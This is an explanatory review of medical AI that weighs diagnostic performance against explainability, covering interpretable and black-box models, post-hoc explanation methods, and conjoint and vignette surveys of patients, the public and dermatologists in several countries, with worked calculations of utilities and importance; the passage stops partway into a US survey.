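# Performance or explanation in medical AI: what patients, the public and professionals prefer, and what this means for regulation and design

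## What performance and explanation mean in medical AI

Medical AI is software that carries out or supports tasks such as reading scans, estimating a patient's risk of a complication or suggesting a diagnosis. Most current systems use machine learning, which means they find a pattern in large numbers of past cases and apply it to new patients instead of following rules written by a person. Some of these systems are very accurate, but not even their developers can follow how they get from a scan to a result. Rules in several jurisdictions still require some form of explanation. Researchers have therefore asked patients, the public and professionals how much they value an explanation compared with a correct answer.

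Studies conflict on whether people value accuracy or explanation more in medical AI. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites a survey of dermatology patients in which explainability carried more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%, and 29.5% against 16.0% among patients with experience of AI). It also cites a study of citizens' juries in the UK, in which 86 to 92% of participants preferred the more accurate system for healthcare when they had to choose. Some of the conflict may arise because "accuracy" and "explanation" can each mean several things.

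### Performance

Performance is how often a system is right. For a test that sorts people into ill and healthy, researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of ill people the test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic values for sensitivity and specificity from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI system sorted scans to be read by one radiologist or two. It also highlighted suspicious findings on the image, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without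 it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have breast cancer. At the trial's rates, screening with AI finds about 81 of the cancers and standard reading finds about 74. Around 150 of the 9,900 healthy women get a false alarm under either procedure. Accuracy in the strict sense, the share of all results that are correct, is 98.3% for both, so it does not show that AI screening finds seven more cancers. A program that declared every woman healthy would be 99% accurate. A survey question about a system that is "98% accurate" therefore does not specify which errors the system makes or who is harmed by them.

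Many systems produce a risk score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Researchers then often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

Studies usually compare a system with doctors, and the result depends on what the doctors may use. For example, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. It used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, turned into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and must request every further detail or test. A language model with access to the full file releases only what they request. A second model scores the final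 diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct.

*Science* published the later evaluation on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. However, the physicians worked alone, whereas in a hospital they might consult specialist colleagues. Simulated cases also cannot establish whether patients would end up healthier.

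Evidence from actual patients supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model real emergency cases at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Surveys that ask people to imagine an AI system more accurate than a doctor therefore no longer describe a hypothetical, at least for diagnosis from written case material. The Swedish trial supports the narrower claim that radiologists detect more cancers with AI than without it.

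### Explainability

Explainability is how far someone can tell a person, in terms that person understands, why a system gave a particular output. Surveys word this in many ways and often treat four different things as one. A tool that predicts falls among hospital patients can illustrate all four.

A nurse may be able to follow the model's logic. For example, if the tool is a sheet that gives points for age, medication and earlier falls, the nurse can add up the points by hand and see that the total passes the threshold.

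A user can also know which factors mattered in one case without knowing the model's logic. A screen might show that a sedative and a fall last month raised a patient's score most, but not how the model combined the two or what the score would have been without either.

Patients may instead receive an explanation in medical terms, of the kind a doctor could give. For example, they may be told that their new tablets cause unsteadiness, so they should ring for help before getting up. This can be sound advice whether or not the software took the tablets into account.

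Finally, people may want to know that AI was used and how its makers tested it. A leaflet could state that software makes the prediction and how often it was right in comparable hospitals. This information does not explain why the tool flagged a particular patient, and a hospital can provide it even for a system whose workings nobody understands.

Which of these people need depends on their task. Hekler and Buettner conclude from earlier studies that patients want to know what a prediction means for their health and treatment options, and care less about the computation. Clinicians, who have to decide whether to act on the output, look for clinical relevance and evidence from testing. A list of the factors that mattered can also help them notice a wrongly entered value. Test results and known limits matter most to regulators deciding whether a product may go on sale. Auditors checking a system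 for bias gain most from being able to follow its logic. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that interpretable models make it possible to detect biases in the training data.

### Interpretable models, black-box models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough that people can follow its workings directly. In the best-known account, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) writes that developers constrain the form of such a model so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the field. She adds that no single definition fits every field. Short lists of if-then rules qualify, as do the hundreds of point scores that physicians have devised. Researchers usually also count logistic regression, which multiplies each factor by a weight, adds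 up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

People cannot follow how a black-box model gets from input to output. According to Rudin, the function may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as with deep neural networks, or its owner may keep it secret. Disclosing the function would end the secrecy but would do little to make a network with millions of parameters understandable. Hekler and Buettner write that most diagnostic AI in clinical use gives a yes-or-no result or a risk score without an explanation. One of their examples is LumineticsCore, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at more than 1,000 sites in the United States.

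Developers can try to make up for this with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the prediction. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which assigns each input factor a share of the prediction. For images, Grad-CAM colours the regions that most influenced the result.

Rudin objects that these explanations cannot be entirely faithful, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box nine times out of ten, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which. Even an explanation that matched every output could misdescribe how the model works, because two models can reach the same outputs using different variables. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both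 correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that names race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, even though the model never used race.

Heat maps also show where a network looked but not what it did there. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the map supporting the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute" for the same photograph. *TTE-CAM* (2026), a paper on medical images, adds that these maps do not directly drive the output. Explanation methods vary in quality, though. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared them across several clinical prediction tasks. They found some too unreliable to trust, but attention weights (numbers inside certain networks that set how much each part of the input counts) explained predictions faithfully when used properly.

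Language models complicate this distinction because they write fluent reasons along with their answers. In Nori and colleagues' MAI-DxO design, a single language model plays five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the quality of the work. The exchange resembles a case conference, and a patient who read it would find many reasons that a doctor could give. But the benchmark scores only the diagnosis and the cost of the tests, so a high score doesn't show that the written reasons are faithful. Those reasons are also outputs of the model, so they can be medically correct and still omit what decided the result, just as Rudin's substitute model can match a prediction without matching the computation behind it.

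### Whether explanation costs accuracy

Many people assume a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, in which more explainable systems are less accurate. *Shaking up the dogma*, by Grote and Buchholz, quotes the philosopher Alex John London's 2019 statement of this usual view, that the most powerful techniques gain accuracy by giving up access to the knowledge inside the machine. The argument is that risk factors interact and their effects often do not rise in a straight line. A large network can represent all of this, unlike a short rule list or a weighted sum.

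One of Rudin's formulas makes the point exact. To build a small logical model, the computer searches for the model f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of terms in f)

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. With λ = 0.01, the model gains another term only if that term reduces error by at least one percentage point. Raising λ gives a shorter model, which can never fit the training cases better and usually fits them worse. This trade-off follows from the mathematics on the training data, but it may not hold for new patients, because a flexible model can also learn chance patterns in the sample that do not recur, which is called overfitting.

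Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. She argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements in a table. Interpretability can raise accuracy, because developers who can see what a model does will find mistakes in their data. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and larger gains came from interpreting results and correcting the data. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, though her experience, while extensive, is that of one researcher.

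Larger comparisons support a moderate version of her claim. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes an analysis of nearly 100 datasets from medicine, finance and other fields. A simple model lost no accuracy in almost 70% of them, but did in the rest. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Johansson and colleagues tested 16 biopharmaceutical tasks and found the opaque models more accurate by a limited margin.

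Recent medical studies often compare logistic regression with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. In *An interpretable multimodal machine learning model integrating transvaginal ultrasound and clinical features*, which concerns thickening of the womb lining after menopause, XGBoost and similar methods overfitted in the way just described, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on the training data but 0.866 to 0.893 on the test data. Logistic regression scored 0.906 on both, and its lead over XGBoost on the test data (0.871) was statistically significant. For stiffness of the aorta, *Association and discriminative value of insulin resistance surrogate markers for aortic stiffness* reports AUCs of 0.938 for XGBoost and 0.931 for logistic regression, a difference that chance could explain. A single decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored only 0.810, so the performance lost by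 choosing an interpretable model depends a good deal on which one a developer picks.

Similar AUCs do not prove that two models perform equally well. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, a study of recovery after surgery for bleeding around the brain, found AUCs of 0.881 for logistic regression and 0.885 for XGBoost. With 78 outcomes, however, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more, and the paper warns against interpreting the result as equivalence.

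Other results favour the complex models. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of stomach cancer surgery, found a pooled performance of 0.846 for two machine-learning models and 0.775 for four regression models, but with so few models the difference was not statistically significant. XGBoost also outperformed a transparent score in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025). The transparent score still improved substantially on the hospital's existing tool, and that comparison may matter more to a hospital choosing its next tool.

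Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, because a pixel means nothing by itself and a short rule list has little to use. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for image-based diagnosis. Researchers have responded by building networks that compute their output from the same evidence they display. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes one that screens for early diabetic eye disease with an AUC of 0.904, reported as comparable to a standard black-box network. Another approach compares parts of a new image with typical examples, or prototypes. According to the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), several studies report that prototype models match black boxes on their benchmarks, though they are more complicated to design and train. The survey found explicit explanations in 17 of the 22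 studies that classified disease and none of the 27 that outlined organs or lesions on a scan.

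## Conjoint surveys that weigh explanation against performance

In a conjoint survey, also known as a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between imaginary systems that differ in several ways at once, and researchers infer from the choices how much each difference mattered. This makes it harder for respondents to favour both accuracy and explanation, as they can when asked about each separately. In conjoint surveys from Denmark, Singapore and Germany, patients or members of the public gave explanation more weight than performance, though how much more depends partly on how the researchers set up the choices and calculated the weights.

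### How a conjoint survey works

Researchers select the attributes, meaning the features that vary between systems, and give each attribute two or more levels. Explanation, for example, might have the levels "full", "partial" and "none". In a choice task, respondents see two or more systems side by side, each with one level of every attribute, and pick one. Researchers normally vary the attributes independently, so that fully explained systems perform well as often as unexplained ones. This lets them separate the effect of explanation on respondents' choices from the effect of performance.

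The analysis relies on random utility theory. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, a choice experiment about medical treatment, describes utility as a subjective measure of how much a person values something, and people are assumed to choose the option with the highest utility. Researchers cannot observe utilities directly, and choices are never perfectly consistent, so the model predicts probabilities. The utility U of a system is the sum of the part-worth utilities of its levels, and the probability that a respondent chooses system i is

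P(i) = exp(U_i) / sum of exp(U_j) over all the options j in the task

If two systems have the same utility, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one is ahead by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only differences between utilities matter in this formula, so researchers usually set the part-worths within each attribute to add up to zero. A negative part-worth means respondents liked a level less than the average level of the same attribute, though they may still have found it acceptable.

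Software then searches for the part-worths that best fit people's choices. A dozen choices provide little information about one person's preferences, so the Danish, Singaporean and German researchers all used hierarchical Bayes estimation. This method estimates each respondent's part-worths from their own choices and the pattern of preferences in the whole sample.

Most researchers report their results as relative importance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 27 studies, give the usual formula:

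relative importance of an attribute = (its highest part-worth − its lowest part-worth) / sum of these ranges over all attributes

The percentages add up to 100 within a study, so adding an attribute that people care about lowers the share of every other attribute. An attribute's share also depends on the range of levels in the survey. Zhang and colleagues mention a survey in which accuracy ran from 60% to 100% while the time to a diagnosis ran only from 0 to 30 minutes. Time might have counted for more if the range had included a wait of several weeks. The review therefore uses relative importance only to describe preferences within each study.

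### What the Danish public chose

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) began the study reported in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* with two focus groups in September 2019. The participants, five or six per group, were aged 27 to 75 and came from a Danish consumer panel. They discussed two scenarios for about two hours. One question was how important it is to explain how AI reaches its decisions, even if this makes the decisions less accurate. The researchers used the discussions and earlier literature to choose six attributes for their conjoint survey.

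They then invited 1,678 people, sampled to represent Danish adults, and 1,027 (61.2%) completed the survey. Respondents imagined that a hospital was using AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. Each person completed 12 choice tasks, each offering three systems and the option "None of these". The questionnaire had 100 versions so that the sample as a whole saw many combinations.

The table gives the average part-worth utilities and the importance percentages that Ploug and colleagues published.

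| Attribute | Levels (part-worth utility) | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Physician responsible (1.900); system responsible (−1.900) | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.106); less explainable (−0.270); no explanation (−0.836) | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested for biased decisions (0.602); not tested (−0.602) | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.267); somewhat better (0.052); equally good (−0.319) | 6.6% |
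| Type of decision | Diagnosis (0.123); treatment planning (−0.123) | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe disease only (0.060); less severe and very severe disease (−0.060) | 1.5% |

Explanation received about four times the weight of performance. But no system in the survey performed worse than a physician, so the 6.6% reflects only the value of outperforming one. The survey also described performance only in words. Ploug and colleagues thought percentages might be hard to understand and suggest false precision, but respondents had to decide for themselves how much better "significantly better" was.

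The logit formula shows what the utilities imply for a particular choice. Suppose system A is as explainable as a physician's decision and performs as well as a physician, while system B performs significantly better but offers no explanation. The two are otherwise identical. Their utilities, leaving out the attributes they share, are

U_A = 1.106 − 0.319 = 0.787

U_B = −0.836 + 0.267 = −0.569

The probability of choosing system A is exp(0.787) / (exp(0.787) + exp(−0.569)), or about 80%. If B came with a partial explanation, this would drop to 69%. These figures are for a hypothetical respondent with average preferences and do not predict how many Danes would choose each system.

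Danish respondents wanted explanations, but having a physician responsible for decisions mattered considerably more to them and could reverse this result. If a physician were responsible for the decisions of the unexplained system B, and system A were responsible for its own, an average respondent would choose B with a probability of about 92%.

Moving from no explanation to a partial one adds 0.566 to a system's utility, slightly less than the 0.586 gained by moving from the lowest performance level to the highest. Moving from a partial explanation to one comparable with a physician's adds another 1.376, so this second step accounts for most of the value of explanation in this survey.

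It is less clear how respondents understood "as explainable as a physician's decision". Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that their results show little about the kind of explanation people want. They think respondents would have expected some limits, because physicians do not explain every detail of a diagnosis either. A patient could plausibly read the phrase as a request for a medical reason rather than an account of how the software calculated its result. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the public wants interpretable models in Rudin's sense.

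The introduction to the choice tasks may also have influenced respondents' choices. Respondents read that AI systems had proved quite good at diagnosis and treatment suggestions, but that they sometimes made errors or treated patients unfairly and could be difficult to explain. This made people think about explanation and discrimination before they made any choices. Ploug and colleagues consider the description accurate and the risk of bias low, but they cannot rule bias out.

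The weight respondents gave to explanation did not differ significantly by gender, age, education, place of residence, trust in health care and technology, or hopes and fears about AI. Chronic illness, a recent hospital stay and visits to a general practitioner made no significant difference to the weight of any attribute, which suggests that patients and healthy people have similar preferences.

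The importance people gave to performance varied more between groups. It was higher among younger people, among men than women (0.337 against 0.300), and in the most urban areas than in the most rural ones (0.354 against 0.271). People who were hopeful about AI also gave performance more weight, although the correlation was only 0.243. Women cared more than men about testing for discrimination (0.682 against 0.542).

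Ploug and colleagues describe all these differences as small. Education is a possible exception, because the weight of performance rose from 0.179 in the least educated group to 0.659 in the most educated, compared with an average of 0.319. Even at twice the average, performance would weigh much less than explanation, but about as much as testing for discrimination.

### Calculating importance from the Danish utilities

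Readers can check the Danish percentages with the standard formula. The range for explanation is 1.106 − (−0.836) = 1.942, and the range for performance is 0.267 − (−0.319) = 0.586. The other ranges are 3.800 for responsibility, 1.204 for discrimination, 0.246 for the type of decision and 0.120 for severity. They add up to 7.898, which gives

explanation: 1.942 / 7.898 = 24.6%

performance: 0.586 / 7.898 = 7.4%

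The same calculation gives 48.1% for responsibility and 15.2% for discrimination. These results are close to the published percentages. The largest gap is for explanation, which Ploug and colleagues put at 27.3%.

A different calculation reproduces all six published figures. It divides each attribute's highest part-worth by the sum of the six attributes' highest part-worths (4.058), which gives 1.106 / 4.058 = 27.3% for explanation and 0.267 / 4.058 = 6.6% for performance. The highest part-worth is exactly half the range for an attribute with two levels, but it can be more or less than half for one with three. Using it instead of the range therefore slightly overstates explanation here and slightly understates performance.

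The ranking stays the same either way. With the standard formula, though, explanation has 3.3 times the weight of performance instead of 4.1 times.

### The same survey in Singapore

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), including Ploug and Holm from the Danish study, adapted the Danish questionnaire for Singapore in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. They kept almost the same attributes and levels but called performance "quality". Between August and October 2023 they invited 1,273 members of an online health survey panel, and 596 (47%) completed the questionnaire. Chinese respondents made up 87% of the sample, so they weighted the answers to match the ethnic composition of the population.

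Responsibility again came first (31.5%), followed by explanation (27.7%) and testing for discrimination (15.9%). Quality received about 9%. The highest-rated levels were the same as in Denmark: a responsible doctor, suggestions as explainable as a doctor's, and a system tested for discrimination.

Differences between groups were again small. Respondents with a bachelor's degree gave responsibility more weight than those without one (33.1% against 29.6%). Older respondents cared slightly less about explanation (the correlation with age was −0.088). Gender, ethnicity, chronic illness and recent use of health care made no significant difference, but with only 17 Malay and 47 Indian respondents, the survey could have detected only large differences between ethnic groups.

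Singapore and Denmark differed much more in their attitudes to AI than in how they ranked the main attributes. In Singapore, 51% of respondents believed strongly or to some extent that AI would cause unintentional harm, compared with 24% in Denmark. More Singaporeans also expected AI to improve quality of life (62%, compared with 35% of Danes). Respondents in both countries gave explanation more weight than performance, so this preference does not seem to depend on a particular national attitude to AI.

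The exact percentages are harder to compare. The figure for responsibility was 46.8% in Denmark and 31.5% in Singapore. For disease severity it was 1.5% in Denmark and about 11% in Singapore, which put severity ahead of quality there. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the countries, but the method of calculation could also produce it.

Suppose half of all respondents want AI only for minor illnesses, and the other half feel just as strongly that it should treat severe ones too. Their preferences cancel out, so the average part-worths for severity are zero and it appears to have no importance. If researchers instead calculate the percentages for each respondent and then average them, severity gets a substantial share, because it influenced everyone's choices. The Danish percentages follow from average part-worths. Toh and colleagues report confidence intervals for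 their percentages and correlate them with age, which suggests that they calculated them for each respondent. The fall in responsibility and the rise in severity are what one would expect from that change in method. Because the methods seem to differ, the near match for explanation (27.3% and 27.7%) may be partly a coincidence.

Toh and colleagues also conclude that Singaporeans had a stronger preference for explanation than for a responsible doctor, because "explained like a doctor's" had the highest part-worth of any level. This conclusion is doubtful because part-worths add up to zero separately within each attribute, so comparing single levels across attributes can mislead. Suppose the two levels of responsibility have part-worths of 2 and −2, and the three levels of explanation have 2.2, −0.9 and −1.3. Explanation then has the highest single value, but switching from the worst level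 to the best adds 3.5 for explanation and 4 for responsibility. The relative importance figures, which put responsibility first, are the better guide.

The respondents belonged to a panel that regularly answers questions about health and ethics, so they may have been more interested in the subject than other Singaporeans. The attributes came from focus groups with about a dozen Danes, and Toh and colleagues note that they may have left out concerns specific to Singapore.

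### Skin cancer patients and dermatologists in Germany

The Danish and Singaporean surveys asked the public about AI in hospitals generally. In the doctoral thesis *The Skin Classification Project*, Haggenmüller (2023) asked patients and dermatologists about one use, diagnosing skin cancer from images. This is the dermatology survey that Hekler and Buettner cite as evidence that patients value explanation more than accuracy.

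Haggenmüller interviewed three patients, three dermatologists and three AI professionals before choosing the attributes. The survey ran online from May 2022 to January 2023, and participants came mainly from eight university clinics, one private practice and melanoma support groups. The analysis included 293 of the 562 participants: 178 patients who had had a suspected skin cancer within the past ten years and 115 dermatologists. Most of the others had not completed the questionnaire.

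The survey split explanation into two attributes. "Explainability" was how far the AI could explain its assessment. At the top level, the system showed both the criteria it had used, such as colour, and the relevant regions of the image. At the next two levels, it showed only the criteria or only the regions. At the two lowest levels, it did not explain individual cases, but at the higher of the two, a clinical trial had shown that it focused on biologically relevant structures. "Traceability" was whether both doctor and patient, only the doctor, or neither could follow the assessment. The AI's accuracy could be worse than, equal to or better than the average dermatologist's.

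The design was adaptive, so later questions depended on earlier answers. Respondents first built their preferred system by choosing a level for each attribute. They then indicated which of various systems they would consider using. If someone kept rejecting systems with a certain feature, the software asked whether that feature was unacceptable, and it asked in a similar way about must-have features. Finally, respondents chose in a kind of tournament between systems that the software had assembled from their previous answers.

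| Attribute | Patients | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 26.6% | 20.4% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 20.6% | 33.2% |
| Traceability | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Integration into routine diagnosis | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Input data | 14.3% | not asked |
| Diagnostic task | not asked | 15.5% |

Patients ranked explainability first, while dermatologists ranked accuracy first. Haggenmüller warns against comparing the percentages between groups, because each group's survey included one attribute that the other's did not. How each group ranked explainability against accuracy is more informative. Patients disagreed more about accuracy than about explainability, with standard deviations of 9.3 and 4.7 percentage points.

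The separate weights for explainability and traceability need some caution. Haggenmüller excluded combinations that seemed unrealistic, so every system that explained individual cases was traceable for at least the doctor, and every system that did not was traceable for nobody. Respondents' choices therefore cannot show how much each attribute contributed to the difference in preference between these two kinds of system. Together, the two attributes account for 46.4% of the weight among patients. Among dermatologists they account for 34.7%, about the same as accuracy.

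At the lowest level of explainability, the system gave no explanation, and the trial had also failed to show that it looked at relevant structures. That failure could reasonably make people doubt the system's reliability, so some of the 26.6% may reflect concern about whether it works properly.

The answers about unacceptable features support this reading. Among patients, 36.5% ruled out a system that didn't explain individual cases and had no trial evidence that it looked at relevant structures. Only 22.5% ruled out a system that had this evidence but still gave no explanations. Among dermatologists, the share fell from 35.7% to 15.7%. The trial evidence seems to have partly made up for the missing explanations, especially for dermatologists.

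A system whose assessment neither the doctor nor the patient could trace was unacceptable to 41.6% of patients and 47.8% of dermatologists. Dermatologists still gave accuracy the most weight. These results are compatible because someone can require a minimum of explanation and then choose the most accurate system that meets it. An average importance percentage does not show such a minimum.

General opposition to AI does not explain these refusals. When asked whether they could imagine AI being used to diagnose skin cancer, 60.7% of patients and 79.1% of dermatologists answered "definitely", and no patient ruled it out. Patients wanted AI to assess every suspicious patch of skin, but they wanted the doctor to reach an independent decision first.

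Patients who had previously taken part in AI research gave explainability 29.5% and accuracy 16.0%, compared with 26.3% and 21.8% among those who had not. Haggenmüller's text reports 103 patients with this experience, but the table of participants lists 50 with experience and 103 without. The wider confidence intervals for the experienced group fit the smaller number. People who volunteer for AI research may also differ from other patients in other ways, so the result does not show that experience with AI makes people value explanation more.

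The sample was also unusual. More than half of the patients had been diagnosed with melanoma, and two thirds went for skin cancer screening more than once a year. Most of the dermatologists worked at university hospitals, and half had taken part in AI research. People with less at stake or less knowledge of the subject might answer differently.

### Other surveys with explanation as an attribute

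Explanation is not usually the most important attribute in conjoint surveys. Zhang and colleagues searched for choice experiments on AI in health care up to March 2026, and classified 11 of the 27 studies in their review as including explainability. Effectiveness, their term for attributes such as accuracy, was the most important attribute in eight of the 11. Responsibility was the most important in two, the Danish and Singaporean surveys, and explainability in one. The review does not include the German survey of patients and dermatologists.

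Even the one study in which explainability came first is doubtful evidence. *Designing Artificial Intelligence-Powered Health Care Assistants to Reach Vulnerable Populations* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2025) asked 300 students in South Africa to choose between AI assistants that provide health information. The assistants differed in eight ways, including cost, data storage, security and language, but none of the eight was about accuracy or the reasons for an output. Language was among the most important, and students strongly preferred an assistant that could use any of South Africa's official languages to one that used only English. The study shows that the students wanted to understand the words an assistant uses, which is a much more basic requirement than explainability.

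*Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China* also gives little evidence about whether respondents wanted reasons for the advice. The nearest of its six attributes to explanation was "linguistic comprehensibility", or how easy the advice was to understand. According to Zhang and colleagues, respondents would pay about 24 yuan for advice that matched their symptoms in 100% of cases instead of 60%, but less than 1 yuan for language of ordinary difficulty instead of difficult language.

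A survey of 396 patients in China, published by Wang and colleagues in 2026, is a closer comparison with Denmark. In the review's classification, the survey's six attributes were effectiveness, explainability, responsibility, fairness, privacy and uncertainty about decisions. The first four have counterparts in the Danish questionnaire. Effectiveness came first and explainability last. Similar lists of attributes can therefore produce opposite rankings of explanation and performance. The Chinese result is the more typical one across the choice experiments in the review.

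## Choice and vignette experiments in which performance counted most

Performance had the largest effect in several experiments from Germany, the United States and China. The two largest, with about 3,000 people each, included AI that performs worse than a doctor, which the Danish survey did not. This difference accounts for much of performance's effect. Only one of the two also varied something close to explanation.

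### Rating hospital AI in Germany

In a vignette experiment, people rate short scenarios whose details vary at random, so they judge one system at a time instead of choosing between several. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people in Germany rated two scenarios, one on diagnosis and one on treatment planning, about a municipal hospital that uses AI to relieve its doctors.

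The 3,030 respondents came from a probability sample, drawn at random from the population rather than recruited from volunteers. The panel deliberately includes a larger share of immigrants and their children than the population does. Kühne and colleagues did not correct for this, because comparisons between scenarios are valid when scenarios are assigned at random. Without the correction, the average ratings are only a rough guide to German opinion.

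The scenarios combined four attributes in 54 ways, and about 56 people saw each combination. The table gives the wording of each level and its effect on support for AI in diagnosis. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (fully in favour) to 7 (complete rejection), so a positive effect means more opposition.

| Attribute | Level | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "Compared with doctors, AI makes wrong decisions just as often" | baseline |
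| | The same, but "less often" | −0.70 |
| | The same, but "more often" | +0.78 |
| Transparency | "The AI is traceable for doctors and is constantly monitored" | baseline |
| | "The AI is partially traceable for doctors and is monitored from time to time" | +0.18 |
| | "The AI is not traceable for doctors and is not monitored" | +0.86 |
| Autonomy | "The AI collaborates with doctors", who decide and inform the patients | baseline |
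| | "The AI makes decisions independently and communicates them to patients" | +0.41 |
| Costs | Costs "remain roughly the same over a period of 10 years" | baseline |
| | Costs "halve" over the same period | +0.07 |
| | Costs "double" over the same period | +0.47 |

Every effect was statistically significant except that of halving costs. The largest was the penalty for a system that doctors cannot trace and nobody monitors. Respondents also rated such a system as riskier for patients (by 0.72 points) and less likely to give them a diagnosis suited to them (by 0.57 points). Partial traceability with occasional monitoring lowered a system's score by only 0.18 points. In Denmark, by contrast, most of the value of explanation came from moving from a partial explanation to one comparable with a physician's.

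The transparency levels combine monitoring with traceability, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Respondents who disliked the worst level may have objected more to the lack of monitoring than to the lack of traceability. The wording also refers to what doctors can trace, so the results do not show whether patients want an explanation themselves.

The average rating for diagnosis was 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. If the effects simply add up, this average and the table imply the following ratings for three systems that leave decisions to doctors and do not change costs:

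- traceable, monitored and wrong as often as doctors: 3.5
- untraceable, unmonitored and wrong less often than doctors: 3.7
- traceable, monitored and wrong more often than doctors: 4.3

People would thus prefer an accurate but untraceable system to a traceable one that makes more mistakes than doctors. But they would like a traceable system that equals doctors about as much as an untraceable one that outperforms them. Reliability came out ahead largely because respondents disliked AI that is worse than a doctor. The gain from outperforming doctors rather than matching them (0.70) was smaller than the penalty for the worst level of transparency (0.86). Kühne and colleagues did not test whether attributes interact, so a combination could be more or less popular than these sums suggest.

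Ratings for treatment planning followed much the same pattern as those for diagnosis. Respondents with more education and those without a migration background reacted more strongly to systems that were untraceable or made decisions alone. Respondents who considered their health worse than average were less critical of AI that made decisions alone. These comparisons come from 102 regression models, so some of the differences between groups are probably due to chance.

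### What explained variance measures

Kühne and colleagues ranked the attributes by explained variance, the share of the variance in ratings that each attribute accounts for. Reliability explained 7.8% to 10.5% of the variance, depending on the question and the scenario. Transparency explained 2.1% to 4.0%, costs up to 1.5% and autonomy up to 1.3%.

The figure for reliability can be roughly reconstructed from the table. Its three levels changed the rating by 0.78, 0 and −0.70. If a third of respondents saw each level, the variance of these effects is 0.365. The ratings themselves had a standard deviation of 1.9, so their variance was 1.9² = 3.61, which gives

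explained variance of reliability = 0.365 / 3.61 = 10.1%

This is close to the published 10.5%, and the difference is about what rounding would produce. The same calculation gives 3.8% for transparency.

Most conjoint surveys report relative importance, which would give very different figures for the same data. The range of effects is 1.48 for reliability, 0.86 for transparency, 0.47 for costs and 0.41 for autonomy, for a total of 3.22. Reliability would therefore have a relative importance of 46% and transparency 27%.

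Explained variance is much lower than relative importance because people disagree about AI for many reasons unrelated to the scenario. Some would reject almost any system and others would welcome it. Relative importance leaves this disagreement out and always adds up to 100%, whereas all four attributes together explained at most 16.8% of the variance. Explained variance also squares the effects, which exaggerates the lead of the strongest attribute. Reliability is 2.7 times as important as transparency by this measure, but only 1.7 times as important by range. The 10.5% for reliability in Germany can't be compared with the 6.6% for performance in Denmark, because the two numbers measure different things.

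### Choosing a visit for a rash in the United States

The clearest American evidence comes from a conjoint survey of 3,000 adults, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in March 2026. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a nearby clinic photographs the rash and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis.

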